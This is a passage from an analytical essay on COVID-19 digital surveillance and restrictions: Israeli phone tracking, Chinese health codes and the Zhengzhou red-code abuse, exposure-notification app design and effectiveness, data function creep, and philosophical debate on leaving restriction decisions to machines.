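The rule depended on whether two people stood within two metres of each other, but GPS and mobile-network data are accurate to 10 or 20 metres at best, according to *Digital risk distribution and COVID-19*. Israel Hayom's *Israel's virus surveillance tool tests its democratic norms* (2021) mentions that location tracking had particular trouble indoors. The imaginary warehouse worker could easily have counted as a close contact despite the wall between him and his colleague.

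The cabinet first authorised the tracking through emergency regulations. *Best Practice Guidance for Digital Contact Tracing Apps* reports that the Supreme Court allowed the tracking to continue only if primary legislation supported it. After a three-week gap in the tracking, Parliament passed a law on 1 July 2020 that provided for a team of ministers to examine whether the country still needed the service's help.

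The Court considered the programme again in early 2021. Justice Isaac Amit said that the law should apply only when the danger was "clear and present", All Israel News reports. In March the Court largely confined the tracking to patients who did not cooperate with human interviewers. The first ruling had made parliament share responsibility for the programme but did not make individual orders more accurate. The March ruling came closer to the least-restrictive test, since an interview can often identify the same contacts with much less intrusion.

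When the government later planned to bring the tracking back, the Comptroller objected that it had sent many people into isolation unnecessarily, according to Ynet.

### Compulsory apps in Moscow and India

Moscow enforced home isolation with its Social Monitoring app, which tracked COVID-19 patients using their calls, location, camera and other phone data, according to *Review and Critical Analysis of Privacy-preserving Infection Tracking and Contact Tracing* (2020). The city tied automatic fines to the app. The same review describes a Polish quarantine app that required a selfie within 20 minutes of an alert.

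With such apps, illness can look like disobedience. A feverish patient who sleeps through an alert leaves the same record as one who has gone shopping. If the fine is automatic, she has to prove that she was in bed.

India made its contact-tracing app, Aarogya Setu, a condition of some work and travel. *A Survey of Requirements for COVID-19 Mitigation Strategies. Part I* (2020), a collection of press reports, records that government and private-sector employees had to download it. The app used Bluetooth and location data to warn people who had been near a known patient, and it shared the data with the government. Some other exposure-notification apps gave similar warnings but were voluntary. Having to install an app is a much lighter burden than quarantine, except for someone who has no smartphone and needs the app to keep their job.

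### How many restricted people were infected

By early August 2020, about 3.5% of the people the Shin Bet had located, or 17,719, had tested positive. The service later reported that the rate had improved to 4.6%, and the Health Ministry calculated 7.3% for the second round after adjusting for relatives and duplicates. About 24% of the contacts whom patients named in interviews tested positive.

The threshold formula compares the burden on an uninfected person (R) with the harm averted by restricting an infected one (H), and can be used to work out what each figure implies.

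| How contacts were found | Share who tested positive | Quarantine is worthwhile if H exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Phone tracking, audit period | 3.5% | about 28 × R |
| Phone tracking, service's later figure | 4.6% | about 21 × R |
| Phone tracking, ministry's adjusted figure | 7.3% | about 13 × R |
| Interviews with patients | about 24% | about 3 × R |

An official who thinks H is nine times R should therefore quarantine only the contacts whom patients name, even if the ministry's more favourable figure is correct.

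The comparison is probably a little unfair to phone tracking. Patients in interviews tend to name family and friends, who spend hours with them and are more likely to catch the virus. The Shin Bet estimated that it had located 40% to 60% of the patients who were not relatives of other patients, and some of these may have been strangers nobody could have named. Staying healthy also doesn't prove that someone was flagged by mistake, because a person can sit beside a patient for an hour without catching the virus. The figures don't separate people who were exposed from people whose phones the service had located wrongly. The false-positive rate also depends heavily on how it is defined. *Best Practice Guidance for Digital Contact Tracing Apps* repeats a rate of 5% from the programme's first month, yet more than 95% of the people located by August had not tested positive.

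The intelligence minister, Eli Cohen, defended the programme in The Jerusalem Post, arguing that it had prevented infections and deaths and spared the economy further harm. The programme did find infected people, almost 30% of confirmed patients by the State Comptroller's count. But a later audit by the State Comptroller of Israel (2021) found that phones and interviews together had identified only 48% of 598,207 confirmed patients as contacts before they were diagnosed. The Comptroller recommended more interviewing, with phone data as a supplement, which fits the evidence well.

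China's codes can't be added to the table because Cong found no assessment before their launch and no study of their effectiveness afterwards, although the authorities held enough data for at least a local study. Liu's interviews show what errors were like but not how common they were, because the sample was small and partly drawn from acquaintances. They also suggest that fear of errors made the data less accurate. A law student with a chronic sore throat and cough told the app she had no symptoms because she doubted it could distinguish her condition from COVID-19.

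### Correcting an order

A student in Tianjin told Liu that his health code turned red in March 2020 for no reason he knew of. The inspector refused to let him into his housing compound, so he climbed the wall. The helpline could only file an appeal, and the person who answered did not tell him what was wrong. At two in the morning the code turned green again, and nobody explained why. The correction was fast, but he couldn't stop the problem from happening again because he didn't know which record had caused it.

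By September 2022, Shanghai residents could use an app to look up the reason for a red or yellow code. They could appeal in the app or by phone and submit proof such as a hospital discharge certificate. This was an improvement, but it helps mainly with facts that are documented, such as recovery from an infection. Hardly any evidence can show that someone was never near a particular stranger.

Many Israelis had this difficulty. Israel Hayom describes people who said inaccurate data had forced them into a needless 14-day quarantine, and a helpline too overwhelmed to deal with appeals properly. An earlier Israel Hayom article (2020) on the Comptroller's findings cited 62% of appeals as evidence of false positives. Even if all of those people were wrongly quarantined, the rate wouldn't apply to everyone the service located. People are more likely to appeal when they know the record is wrong,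 for instance because they were at home alone all day. Others may have had a good case but given up on the helpline.

The Comptroller recommended that the Health Ministry reconsider the wording of its text messages so that they reflected the location findings more precisely, and that the Shin Bet use appeals to find faults in its tools. The Comptroller also recommended that test centres check which phone number each patient had used over the previous 14 days. If a man gave his daughter's number, the Shin Bet could trace her movements instead of his and quarantine the people she had met.

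A message that gave the time and place of the supposed contact would help people challenge it. They could reply, for example, that they had been in a passing car or had lent their phone to a friend. But the same details might also reveal who the patient was.

### Red codes for bank depositors

In April 2022, four rural banks in Henan stopped customers from withdrawing their savings. Customers travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money, and in June some customers' health codes turned red when they scanned in at the main railway station. Chang and Luo (2022), in *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app*, report that official data showed no risk areas in the city at the time. An employee on the city's hotline blamed a database error.

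The city's discipline authorities investigated and found that officials had deliberately given red codes to 1,317 depositors. According to the commission's figures, which Shen and Wang reproduce, 446 of them got red codes when they entered Zhengzhou. The other 871 were elsewhere and got theirs when they scanned a site code that someone had sent them.

China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* reports that Feng Xianbin, who headed the social governance department of the city's epidemic-control centre, decided with his deputy to have health codes changed. They had two other officials and a deputy manager of Zhengzhou Big Data Development carry out the decision. Feng was also executive deputy head of the city's Communist Party commission for political and legal affairs, so a man with responsibilities for public order could have people's health codes changed. The authorities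 dismissed him from his posts, demoted his deputy and gave demerits to the other three.

Two officials had the software overridden to restrict more than a thousand depositors for a reason unrelated to infection, and three others carried out the instruction. A program that followed the official criteria would not have turned the depositors red for having frozen bank accounts, which are not a risk factor for COVID-19. The human power to override software is often meant to protect individuals from it, but here that power made the abuse possible.

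The technology still made the abuse much easier. Without it, police would have had to identify the depositors and stop them one at a time. Guards at any station or shop could turn away a depositor whose code was red, and they had no particular reason to doubt the code.

Depositors exposed the scheme by comparing their codes and talking to journalists. The codes of one woman and four relatives in the same household registration all turned red on 14 June, then green again that day after intensive media coverage, according to Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*. The inquiry's announcement did not explain how the officials had obtained the banks' customer details. The penalties were disciplinary, so they gave the depositors no remedy.

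It seemed to happen again in July. Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) reports that nine depositors from different provinces said their codes had turned red. One of them noticed at 6 a.m., called the Zhengzhou hotline two hours later and saw her code turn green within minutes. The city's data bureau blamed a fault during a system upgrade and said it had fixed the fault by 8 a.m. Her times fit that explanation, but they would also fit a deliberate order withdrawn after people complained, and she had no way of knowing which had happened.

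Israel's programme seems to have stayed closer to its purpose. The Shin Bet kept the data on separate servers and deleted it, at first after 7 days and later after 14. But the Comptroller found four incidents in which the agency broke rules or procedures in ways that could affect privacy. A parliamentary subcommittee withheld parts of the audit on national security grounds, which limits what outsiders can check.

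China sharply reduced its use of health codes at the end of 2022, and people no longer needed a green code to enter shops, use public transport or travel between cities. Some local governments adapted the apps for other services. Beijing, for example, combined its code with an app for housing and social security. Shen and Wang want to keep the system available for future pandemics, under a national law that would define who may change a code's colour, make the rules public and give wronged people a legal remedy. Other experts they cite want the system withdrawn completely.

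They argue for keeping it partly because local governments have already spent money on it, which is a weak reason if the system is dangerous. Their proposed law would be an improvement, but Feng and the others had already violated provincial rules on changing codes, so the law would probably also need to require officials to record every manual change and its medical grounds, and to send that record to someone outside the local chain of command.

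## Privacy against public-health benefit

China's health codes and Israel's phone tracking gave officials records about named people. Many other governments chose exposure notification, a phone system that warns people who were near someone later found infected. In the most private form of this system, the authorities never learn who received a warning. That prevents much of the abuse seen in Zhengzhou, but officials also can't check whether people who were warned stayed at home, and they have trouble measuring how many infections the system prevents.

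### How a phone warns a stranger

Suppose the warehouse worker and his colleague both have such an app. Each phone creates a random key every day and uses it to generate short codes, which change every 10 to 20 minutes and are broadcast over Bluetooth. For about two weeks, each phone also stores the codes it receives, with the time and signal strength. At this stage, the only records of the meeting are on the two phones.

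When the colleague tests positive, the app asks her permission to upload her daily keys for the days she was probably infectious. A server publishes them without her name. The worker's phone regularly downloads all newly published keys, works out the codes each key would have produced, and compares them with the codes it has stored. A match shows that he was near an infected person, but not who that person was.

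The app then calculates a risk score. In a made-up version, 20 minutes at close range count in full and 30 minutes at medium range count half, which makes 35 points. If the colleague was half as infectious that day as at her peak, the score falls to 17.5. The worker then gets a warning if the threshold is 15, but not if it is 20. Signal strength is also a poor guide to distance, because it depends on which pocket the phone is in, and Bluetooth passes through many walls.

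### Matching on a server or on the phone

Systems differ mainly in where the matching takes place.

| Design | Who finds the contacts | What officials can learn | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central records on everyone | An authority, from everyone's locations or contacts | Where people went or whom they met, infected or not | Almost everything, if the authority leaks or misuses it |
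| Central matching after diagnosis | A server, from lists that infected users upload | Who was infected and whom they had met | The social contacts of infected users |
| Matching on the phone | Each user's own phone | Mostly totals | An infected user's diagnosis, if a contact can work out who caused a warning |

Israel's phone tracking relied on central records, while Singapore's app, TraceTogether, matched contacts centrally after a diagnosis. Central matching lets epidemiologists see which workplaces produce clusters. It also lets a contact tracer ring a worker who has been flagged as a contact, ask whether a wall separated him from the infected person, and arrange food or sick pay. If matching happens on the phone, officials can't see the pattern of contacts, and the worker has to ask for that help himself.

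A contact-tracing app can reveal to other users who was infected. Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2020), in *COVI White Paper*, describe how a hotel with 1,000 rooms could find out which guests later tested positive. The hotel needs only ten phones with the app, because ten phones allow 1,024 combinations and it can switch on a different combination near each room. If phones 1, 3 and 5 later receive a warning about 1 June and the others don't, the infected guest is the one whose room had that combination that day. Bengio and colleagues conclude that technology can't remove such risks entirely, so users and governments should decide how much loss of privacy they will tolerate.

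Apple and Google made part of the decision between privacy and public-health benefit for governments. Apple restricts how iPhone apps can use Bluetooth in the background, which made independent contact-tracing apps unreliable. In spring 2020, the two companies released a shared system that avoided the problem, but only for health authorities that accepted their conditions. Use had to be voluntary, contacts had to be matched on the phone, and the app could not collect location data. A government that wanted to match contacts centrally had to use an app that worked badly on iPhones.

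The UK began with central matching. *Public acceptance of privacy-encroaching policies to address the COVID-19 pandemic* (Lewandowsky, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) recounts that more than 170 security and privacy experts, including Lewandowsky, warned against it in an open letter in April 2020, and that the government switched to the Apple and Google system two months later. In April 2021 the companies blocked an update to the new app that would have asked infected users to share the list of venues they had visited. The companies' conditions probably protected many people from badly designed government systems. But voters who disagreed could not change them, which is uncomfortable in national health policy.

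### What the NHS app achieved

The NHS COVID-19 app, which matched contacts on users' phones, launched in England and Wales on 24 September 2020. Using a model based on the number of warnings, Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues (2021) estimated that the app had averted 284,000 cases by the end of December (range 108,000 to 450,000). Their statistical comparison of similar neighbouring areas with different levels of app use gave an estimate of 594,000 (range 317,000 to 914,000). There were 1.9 million recorded cases in the period (Kendall 2021, *Impact of NHS COVID 19 app*).

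Kendall, a co-author, acknowledges that it was hard to tell how much of the difference between areas was due to the app. Cautious people may be more likely to install the app and also less likely to catch the virus. Comparing similar areas reduces this problem but can't eliminate it.

A change to the settings provides better evidence that the app itself made a difference. An update on 29 October 2020 lowered the risk threshold for warnings, and the app began to send 2.9 times as many per infected user. The estimated preventive effect rose by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. These figures suggest that each additional warning prevented 74% to 95% as many infections as each earlier one. The old threshold had apparently left out many contacts who were nearly as risky as those it included.

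Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, extended the modelling to the app's first year. They estimated that contact tracing through the app averted about 1 million cases (450,000 to 1.4 million), 44,000 hospital cases (20,000 to 60,000) and 9,600 deaths (4,600 to 13,000). For each day, they multiplied five quantities:

cases averted = warnings × share infected × share of infectious period affected × reduction in risky contacts × later infections each would have caused

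The third quantity covers the time between the warning and the moment when the person would have found out anyway, for example by developing symptoms. Suppose the app sends 1,000 warnings, 6% of the recipients are infected, and the warning affects half of their infectious period. If they reduce risky contacts by 60%, and each would otherwise have started a chain of eight infections, the warnings avert 144 cases. (The half and the eight are invented.)

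The 60% reduction is Kendall and colleagues' central assumption for the months before the Delta variant, and they assumed 40% afterwards. The ranges around their estimates come from varying this reduction between 38% and 82% for the earlier period and between 20% and 60% for the later one, and are not confidence intervals from an experiment. The evidence is weakest on how people behaved after a warning. Some of the authors also worked for the UK Health Security Agency, which ran the app, or for Zühlke Engineering, which helped to build it.

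The estimate that the app prevented a million cases is plausible even though most people didn't use it, but it depends heavily on assumptions about long chains of infection. At the app's peak, 29% of people old enough to use it had contact tracing switched on. If a quarter of people have it on and mix at random, only one contact in 16 is between two users. Only about half of users who tested positive agreed to warn others, which leaves about one contact in 32. But users often know other users, which raises that share, and small reductions in transmission compound. Cutting transmission by 2% in every generation of infections leaves 18% fewer infections in the tenth.

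The app sent about 7 million warnings that year, or roughly seven for each case averted. If the average warning led to a week at home, preventing one infection took about 50 person-days of restriction, or about 110 using the lowest estimate of cases averted. Both figures are below the 150 that determined the choice between the city's two policies in the earlier example.

The relevant figure for a person who receives a warning is the probability that they are infected. SPS's *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* reports that about 6% of those warned in the first three months later tested positive. If 6% was the true infection rate, the threshold formula justifies quarantine only if H is more than about 16 times R. But many infected people never reported a test. National surveys found 1.5 to 3 times as many infections as recorded cases, and if the same was true of people who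 received warnings, between 9% and 18% were infected. H would then have to exceed only 5 to 10 times R. A preprint described in *Automated Exposure Notification for COVID-19* also found a higher rate in Zurich, where 17% of those the SwissCovid app told to quarantine tested positive.

Some of this uncertainty results from the app's privacy protections. The NHS app did not track location or record whether people followed its advice, and it couldn't distinguish one user who reported tests on several days from several infected users. Kendall and colleagues couldn't repeat the comparison between areas for the full year, partly because people were travelling more and the app didn't show where they went. A central system could have reduced some of this uncertainty, but it would also have given officials a record of the contacts of millions of people, most of them healthy.

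### A rule that reached back five days, then two

In July 2021, infections rose in England and Wales as the last restrictions ended, and the NHS COVID-19 app sent nearly 700,000 warnings in its busiest week. Supermarkets, factories and train operators complained that too many staff were at home during what newspapers called the "pingdemic".

At the beginning of August, the government changed the app's rule for infected users without symptoms. The app had been warning people who were near them in the five days before the positive test, but now it covered only the last two days. Suppose the worker sat beside his colleague on Monday, and she tested positive on Friday without ever feeling ill. Under the new rule he would go to work without knowing about the contact, whereas before he would have received an alert to stay at home.

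The worker's chance of infection was the same under the two-day and five-day settings. Nothing about the virus required either period. A longer period catches more infected contacts but also sends more uninfected ones home, so the choice depended on how the government weighed these effects. An app warning, unlike a call from a contact tracer, did not create a legal duty to stay at home, because the government couldn't know who had received one. But although ministers announced the change, the worker could hardly weigh his risk without a warning.

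There was also a public-health reason to send fewer warnings. The number of phones with contact tracing switched on fell from 13.9 million in late June to 10.6 million in late September, and Kendall and colleagues think the large number of warnings may have contributed. The app covers a contact only if both people have tracing switched on, so a fall of that size reduces the share of contacts covered by about 42% if users mix at random. A cautious rule that sends more warnings may protect fewer people if many users respond by switching tracing off.

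Warnings had also become less informative. In May 2021, users who had recently received one were 26 times as likely to report a positive test as a random adult was to test positive. The ratio fell sharply in summer, mostly because infection had become common among everyone else. The people warned were not necessarily less likely to be infected than before, but keeping them at home was harder to justify when neighbours with only somewhat lower risk were going to nightclubs.

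From 16 August the government advised fully vaccinated contacts to take a test instead of staying at home. This was probably better than shortening the isolation period, because a test costs an uninfected person much less than a week's wages and can still detect many infections.

### COVI, and the case for using more data

The NHS app warned people only after a contact had tested positive. COVI, an app designed at the Montreal AI institute Mila, would have warned them earlier. If a worker's colleague developed a cough on Tuesday and got her test result on Friday, her phone would have used her symptoms, age, health conditions and recent contacts to estimate how infectious she had been on each of the last 14 days. When the estimate for a day changed, her phone would have sent one of 16 risk levels to the phones she had been near that day. The worker's phone would have updated his risk and might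 have advised him to avoid the canteen several days before the NHS app would have warned him.

COVI, a proposed contact-tracing app, would not have shown users their estimated infection risk, because its designers feared that people would react to it in unhelpful ways. It would instead have given advice ranging from ordinary precautions to full quarantine. Personal details would have stayed on the phone unless a user volunteered them for research, and an independent non-profit would have kept the volunteered data for at most 90 days.

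Bengio, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Infectiousness for Proactive Contact Tracing*, used the same epidemic simulator to train and test neural networks that predict how infectious app users are. They compared the networks with ordinary yes-or-no tracing at the same average number of daily contacts. With 60% of people using the app, ordinary tracing reduced the reproduction number by 12% compared with no tracing, while the two neural networks reduced it by 25% and 31%. The networks also sent far fewer healthy people into quarantine. A companion study using the same kind of simulation, *COVI-AgentSim* (Muller and Bengio, 2020), found that even hand-written rules using symptoms and other personal data prevented more ill health per working hour lost than ordinary tracing did.

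Those are large advantages, and they would matter most to people like the warehouse worker, who lose pay whenever an app is wrong. But each test involved only 3,000 simulated people over 50 days, and nobody knows whether the networks would have worked as well on symptoms reported by real users. The predictions depend on what people tell the app, and some hide their symptoms, as the Chinese law student did. COVI was voluntary and could not enforce quarantine, so its users would have had less reason to lie than she did, unless employers started asking to see its advice.

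Earlier warnings also required more disclosure. In a yes-or-no system, people who never test positive reveal nothing about their health to their contacts. With COVI, nearly every user would have sent risk messages, and reporting a cough could have changed the message a neighbour's phone received. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged this in the white paper and thought the extra protection was worth it.

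Canada's government did not adopt the app. In *Federal government rules out adoption of Mila Institute's COVID-19 contact-tracing app*, Patriquin (2020) cites an unnamed source who said that the government was concerned about the amount of data and that several provinces preferred the simpler Apple and Google system. Mila had a working test version and had appointed two former judges to oversee privacy. In July 2020 the team announced that it would not release COVI, to avoid splitting users between competing apps.

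Canada instead used COVID Alert, which relied on the Apple and Google system. The app averted at most 10,894 infections and 101 deaths between March and July 2021 in the six provinces that used it most, according to *The epidemiological impact of the Canadian COVID Alert app*. This small benefit doesn't show that rejecting COVI was a mistake, because an app that asks for a medical history may put off so many users that its better predictions can't make up for the loss. Canada never tried COVI, so nobody knows how many people would have installed it.

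### Promises about data

Singapore's government told users of its TraceTogether app that it would use their data only for contact tracing. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations, under a general power to demand evidence. By then, nearly 80% of residents were using the app or a wearable version. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister who had given the earlier assurance, said he had not been thinking of that power, and disclosed that the police had already used it in a murder case.

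Parliament responded in February by allowing police to access the data only for seven kinds of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and rape. Users had accepted the app on different terms, and the new law confirmed an exception they had not been told about. Some people will still think a murder inquiry is a good enough reason to use the data.

Ishmaev, Dennis and van den Hoven (2021), in *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic*, call this danger function creep, the use of data for purposes other than the one people were told about. A technical limit would have protected Singaporeans better than the promise did. TraceTogether's operators could link its codes to registered users. The Apple and Google system would have had no such register, so the police would have had much less to demand.

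Norway launched its first contact-tracing app, Smittestopp, in April 2020. The app collected GPS locations and Bluetooth contacts and stored them centrally. People who wanted warnings also had to let the authorities use their data for research. In June, the national data protection authority announced that it intended to ban the app's data processing, and the public health institute stopped collecting data and deleted what it had. Few Norwegians were infected by then and relatively few used the app, so tracking people's movements would prevent fewer infections. This weakened the case for the app even though the software had not changed. In December, Norway released a replacement based on the Apple and Google system.

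The centrally stored data had scientific value. *Nationwide rollout reveals efficacy of epidemic control through digital contact tracing* used contacts recorded by the Norwegian app to measure how well phones detected one another, then modelled how an epidemic would grow at different levels of app use. Such research doesn't need a permanent record of a whole country. A month of detailed data from a few thousand volunteers could answer many of the same questions, although volunteers may not be typical of the population.

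### What a certificate showed at the door

The EU Digital COVID Certificate, which member states began to use in July 2021, revealed information about the holder to whoever checked it. Italy called its version the Green Pass. The certificate's QR code contained the holder's name and date of birth, details of a vaccination, test or recovery, and a digital signature. The checker's phone verified the signature with a list of public keys and did not have to contact a health database, so the issuing authority did not learn which restaurants or offices the holder had entered.

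Italy's official checking app showed only the holder's name, date of birth and whether the certificate was valid. But the certificate's code was signed, not encrypted, so anyone who scanned it with different software could read the medical details too. EU law forbade checkers from keeping the data, a rule that protected holders only if checkers obeyed it.

Even a yes-or-no check can disclose a medical fact. After Italy removed the testing option for workers over 50, an employer who saw a worker refused entry could infer that the worker had probably been neither vaccinated nor recently infected. Redesigning the check cannot prevent this, because the rule made that fact a condition of work, so a government that wants employers to know less has to change the rule.

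The regulation behind the certificate was due to expire after one year. The EU extended it once, and it lapsed on 30 June 2023. Ishmaev and colleagues had warned that governments might ignore such sunset clauses and keep emergency surveillance after the crisis, but this clause did end the certificate, though a year late. It protected liberty by default because the certificate would end unless lawmakers voted to keep it.

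In June 2023 WHO adopted the EU's certificate system as the basis for a global network for checking health documents, and the amended International Health Regulations, which came into force for most countries in September 2025, allow such documents to be digital. A shared system could spare countries from rushing to build incompatible ones in the next pandemic. It also makes certificate requirements easier to impose, so governments may consider them for milder threats. An expiry date in each new law would guard against this better than a general promise of restraint.

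### How much of the dilemma can design remove?

Ishmaev and colleagues argue that the common assumption that a society must give up privacy to protect health often rests on a false dilemma, because better design could create a third option. They also point out that earlier decisions create some dilemmas, as when a government cuts hospital budgets and then can avoid overcrowding only with harsh restrictions. In their view, privacy is partly a common good like health, and people who don't trust a system won't use it.

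Exposure notification is good evidence that public-health tools can work with less personal data. It let phones warn strangers who had shared a bus without a central record of who had been there, which had seemed necessary in early 2020. Designers can also leave out data that turns out to be useless, like the ages and genders on Greece's arrival forms.

Those design improvements move the whole Pareto front towards more privacy and more health, but officials still have to choose a point on it, and that choice is harder. COVI's white paper, for example, calls the choice between saving lives and respecting rights a "false dilemma", yet it accepts additional privacy risks to give earlier warnings. Canada's government was apparently less willing to accept those risks. Neither COVI's designers nor the government had overlooked a design that would have given users COVI's predictions while, like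 the NHS app, disclosing nothing about people who had never tested positive.

The evidence on whether privacy increases use is mixed, though the claim is plausible. Lewandowsky and colleagues surveyed 2,000 people in the UK in late March 2020 and another 1,500 in April, asking each person about one of several imagined tracking systems. In the mildest, people chose whether to install an app. In the most severe, the government tracked every phone, fined or arrested people who broke lockdown, and could order individuals into quarantine. The April survey added a version in which phones exchanged anonymous messages over Bluetooth.

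Most people accepted tracking, and more did so when it had a time limit, an opt-out or other privacy safeguards. But the first wave of deaths was near its peak when people answered, and nobody had to install anything. The questions also differed. People who read about a voluntary app said whether they would use it, while those who read about compulsory tracking said whether it was acceptable. Someone may well approve of tracking in principle but not want it on her own phone, so the two sets of answers can't simply be ranked.

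People's later behaviour was less encouraging for supporters of voluntary systems. By late October 2020, the NHS app had only half the downloads thought necessary to halt the virus, despite its strong privacy protection. The number of active users grew again in spring 2021, when pubs and other venues had to record their visitors and the app was a convenient way to check in. Privacy may be necessary to win over some people, but many others seem to need a practical reason to use the app. Ishmaev and colleagues would see a danger in that, because an app isn't really voluntary if people need it to go to a pub or to work.

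Certificates divided people more. Lewandowsky and colleagues found considerable support for immunity passports, but about 20% of respondents strongly opposed them. *Ethical Attitudes toward COVID-19 Passports*, a Spanish study by Arias-Oliva, Pelegrín-Borondo and colleagues (2021), found that people were more favourable if they thought the passports were fair, benefited them personally or did more good than harm. These and two other moral judgements accounted for 88% of the variation in attitudes, though the figure may be inflated because people who like a policy tend to rate it well on every question. Fairness was less closely linked to attitudes toward passports for leisure than toward passports for travel.

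Governments can use surveys like these to learn which safeguards would make a system more acceptable, and a time limit is an easy one to add. But the results don't settle what a government may impose on the 20% who strongly object, especially if being overruled on certificates also means they lose their jobs.

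## Must the moral choice stay with people?

Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that a machine can't decide well how much the warehouse worker should lose so that his colleagues are safer. Others argue that a machine shouldn't make that choice even if it could do so well. Better AI might overcome the first objection but not the second, which is about who has the right to decide.

### Reckoning and judgment

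In a 2020 Observer column, Kenan Malik argued that even perfect knowledge of the infection risk would not settle, for example, whether to reopen schools. Somebody would still have to decide how much illness among teachers and grandparents a term of schooling is worth.

Malik used the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith's distinction between reckoning and judgment. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, the abstract of a talk, Smith used "reckoning" for the kind of calculation that computers excel at. He used "judgment" for dispassionate, deliberative thought that suits the situation and rests on ethical commitment and responsible action. He expected reckoning systems to change the world but saw nothing in current AI that approached judgment.

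*On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quotes Smith's 2019 book at length. Smith wrote there that a system capable of real understanding must care about the difference between right and wrong, whereas nothing matters to the computers people have built. He feared that people would rely on reckoning in situations that need judgment, and that they would be so impressed by reckoning that they would start to expect only that from one another. A minister who says he has no choice about restrictions because of the reproduction number may already be treating reckoning as a substitute for judgment.

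As an argument about restrictions, this becomes:

- Deciding whether to close a school or keep a man from his job takes judgment as well as prediction.
- Judgment requires a decider to whom the outcome matters.
- Nothing matters to a computer of any kind that people now know how to build.
- So people should not leave the decision to a computer.

Malik's example supports only the claim that prediction isn't enough to make a decision, which is as true for a human minister as for a computer. An optimiser can turn a forecast into a decision if someone gives it a weight, such as 150 restricted person-days for each infection. The weight has to come from somewhere other than the forecast, but the example doesn't show that it has to come from a person. That further conclusion depends on Smith's claim about caring.

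Smith's standard for judgment is very demanding, and he himself called judgment something to which human thinking should aspire. An official who must sign four hundred quarantine orders before noon isn't exercising it. If officials often fall short, their capacity for judgment is a weak reason to prefer them, and it makes more sense to compare how well actual officials and actual machines decide. A utilitarian would go further and reject the distinction between judgment and calculation, since he thinks the right policy is whichever produces the most welfare, and finding it requires calculation. But somebody would still have to choose utilitarianism for the machine, and many citizens would object to that choice.

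Joseph Weizenbaum made a similar argument decades earlier. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist mostly by turning the user's statements into questions, and he was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, quoted in Berry's *The Limits of Computation* (2023), he accepted that computers could make judicial and psychiatric decisions but held that they "ought not be given such tasks". He wrote that they might even reach correct decisions, but always on bases that no human being should accept.

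A longer extract in *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) adds a different reason. Since nobody now has a way to make computers wise, Weizenbaum wrote, nobody should now give them tasks that demand wisdom. This objection would no longer apply if somebody built a wise computer. The objection about unacceptable bases would still apply, but it is harder to defend. Suppose a program sends the warehouse worker home because of his postcode, and he turns out to be infected. The decision was correct, but its basis was bad. That basis would have been just as bad if an official had used it, and a programmer can remove postcodes from the model.

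### Who answers for a mistake?

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) began a long debate about responsibility for machines that learn. People traditionally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. But if the machine learns, neither can fully predict its behaviour, so Matthias argued that neither can be held responsible for it. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

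*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies the problem to war. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asks who is to blame. The programmers may have warned the army about the risk, and they can't control what a learning system does later, any more than parents control their grown-up children. The commanding officer accepted a risk, as an officer does when firing artillery, but the more freely the weapon chooses its targets, the less fair it is to blame the officer. Nobody can meaningfully punish the machine, because it can't suffer in a way that would evoke sympathy. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commander's control but not mature enough to bear the blame. He concludes that using the weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that somebody can be held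 responsible for each death.

A version for restrictions would be:

- A state may impose a serious burden on someone only if some person can fairly answer for it when it is wrong.
- Nobody can fairly answer for a decision that no designer or user could foresee or control.
- Learning systems make decisions of that kind.
- So a state may not let learning systems impose serious burdens.

The argument fits poorly with the systems that governments used against COVID-19. Israel's phone tracking applied a fixed rule about distance and time. Eva did learn, but people had set its goal and its designers could explain its method. Anyone who chooses a threshold also knows in advance that it will confine some uninfected people, even if nobody can name them. These systems are much closer to Sparrow's artillery than to his robot. Whoever decides to fire artillery is responsible even though the gunner can't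 predict where every shell will land.

Many people can usually be held responsible for a machine's decision. Malik (2023), in *moral outsourcing from humans to machines*, discusses Reid, a man jailed after a false match by facial-recognition software. People built and trained the software, chose to use it, accepted the match without question, described it as a "credible source" to get a warrant, and ignored Reid's protests. Malik borrows the term "moral outsourcing" from the social scientist Rumman Chowdhury for the habit of blaming machines for such decisions. With so many people involved, each may feel hardly responsible, as with the officer and the engineer in the traveller's case. Governments can fix much of this by naming one official who must answer for the system.

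Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, cites a European Commission report on autonomous vehicles, which lists five kinds of responsibility that may be missing. There may be nobody to explain a harm publicly, to blame for it, or to pay for it, nobody with a duty to prevent it, or nobody who makes a habit of taking responsibility. If a faulty score costs the warehouse worker a week's wages, a law could make the state pay without anyone having to prove fault, and could require a minister to explain what happened. There may still be nobody to blame, but Daniel Tigard, whom Danaher also discusses, thinks nothing is missing in such a case because the demand to blame somebody was mistaken.

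That may not satisfy the worker. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, connect the debate to an older one about "reactive attitudes", feelings such as resentment and gratitude that people have in response to how others treat them. The worker can't usefully resent a score, but he can resent a minister who accepted a high error rate because most of those wrongly sent home would be shift workers. The minister seems a more appropriate target anyway.

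Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reply to Sparrow that the crucial moral question is whether a weapon redistributes risk fairly, not who is responsible for it. This is partly right for pandemic restrictions. A system with a named person in charge is still unjust if its errors fall mainly on the people least able to bear them. But software faults and new variants can make a distribution that was designed to be fair unfair in practice, and someone with a duty to answer for the system is more likely to check for this.

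### Rule by algorithm

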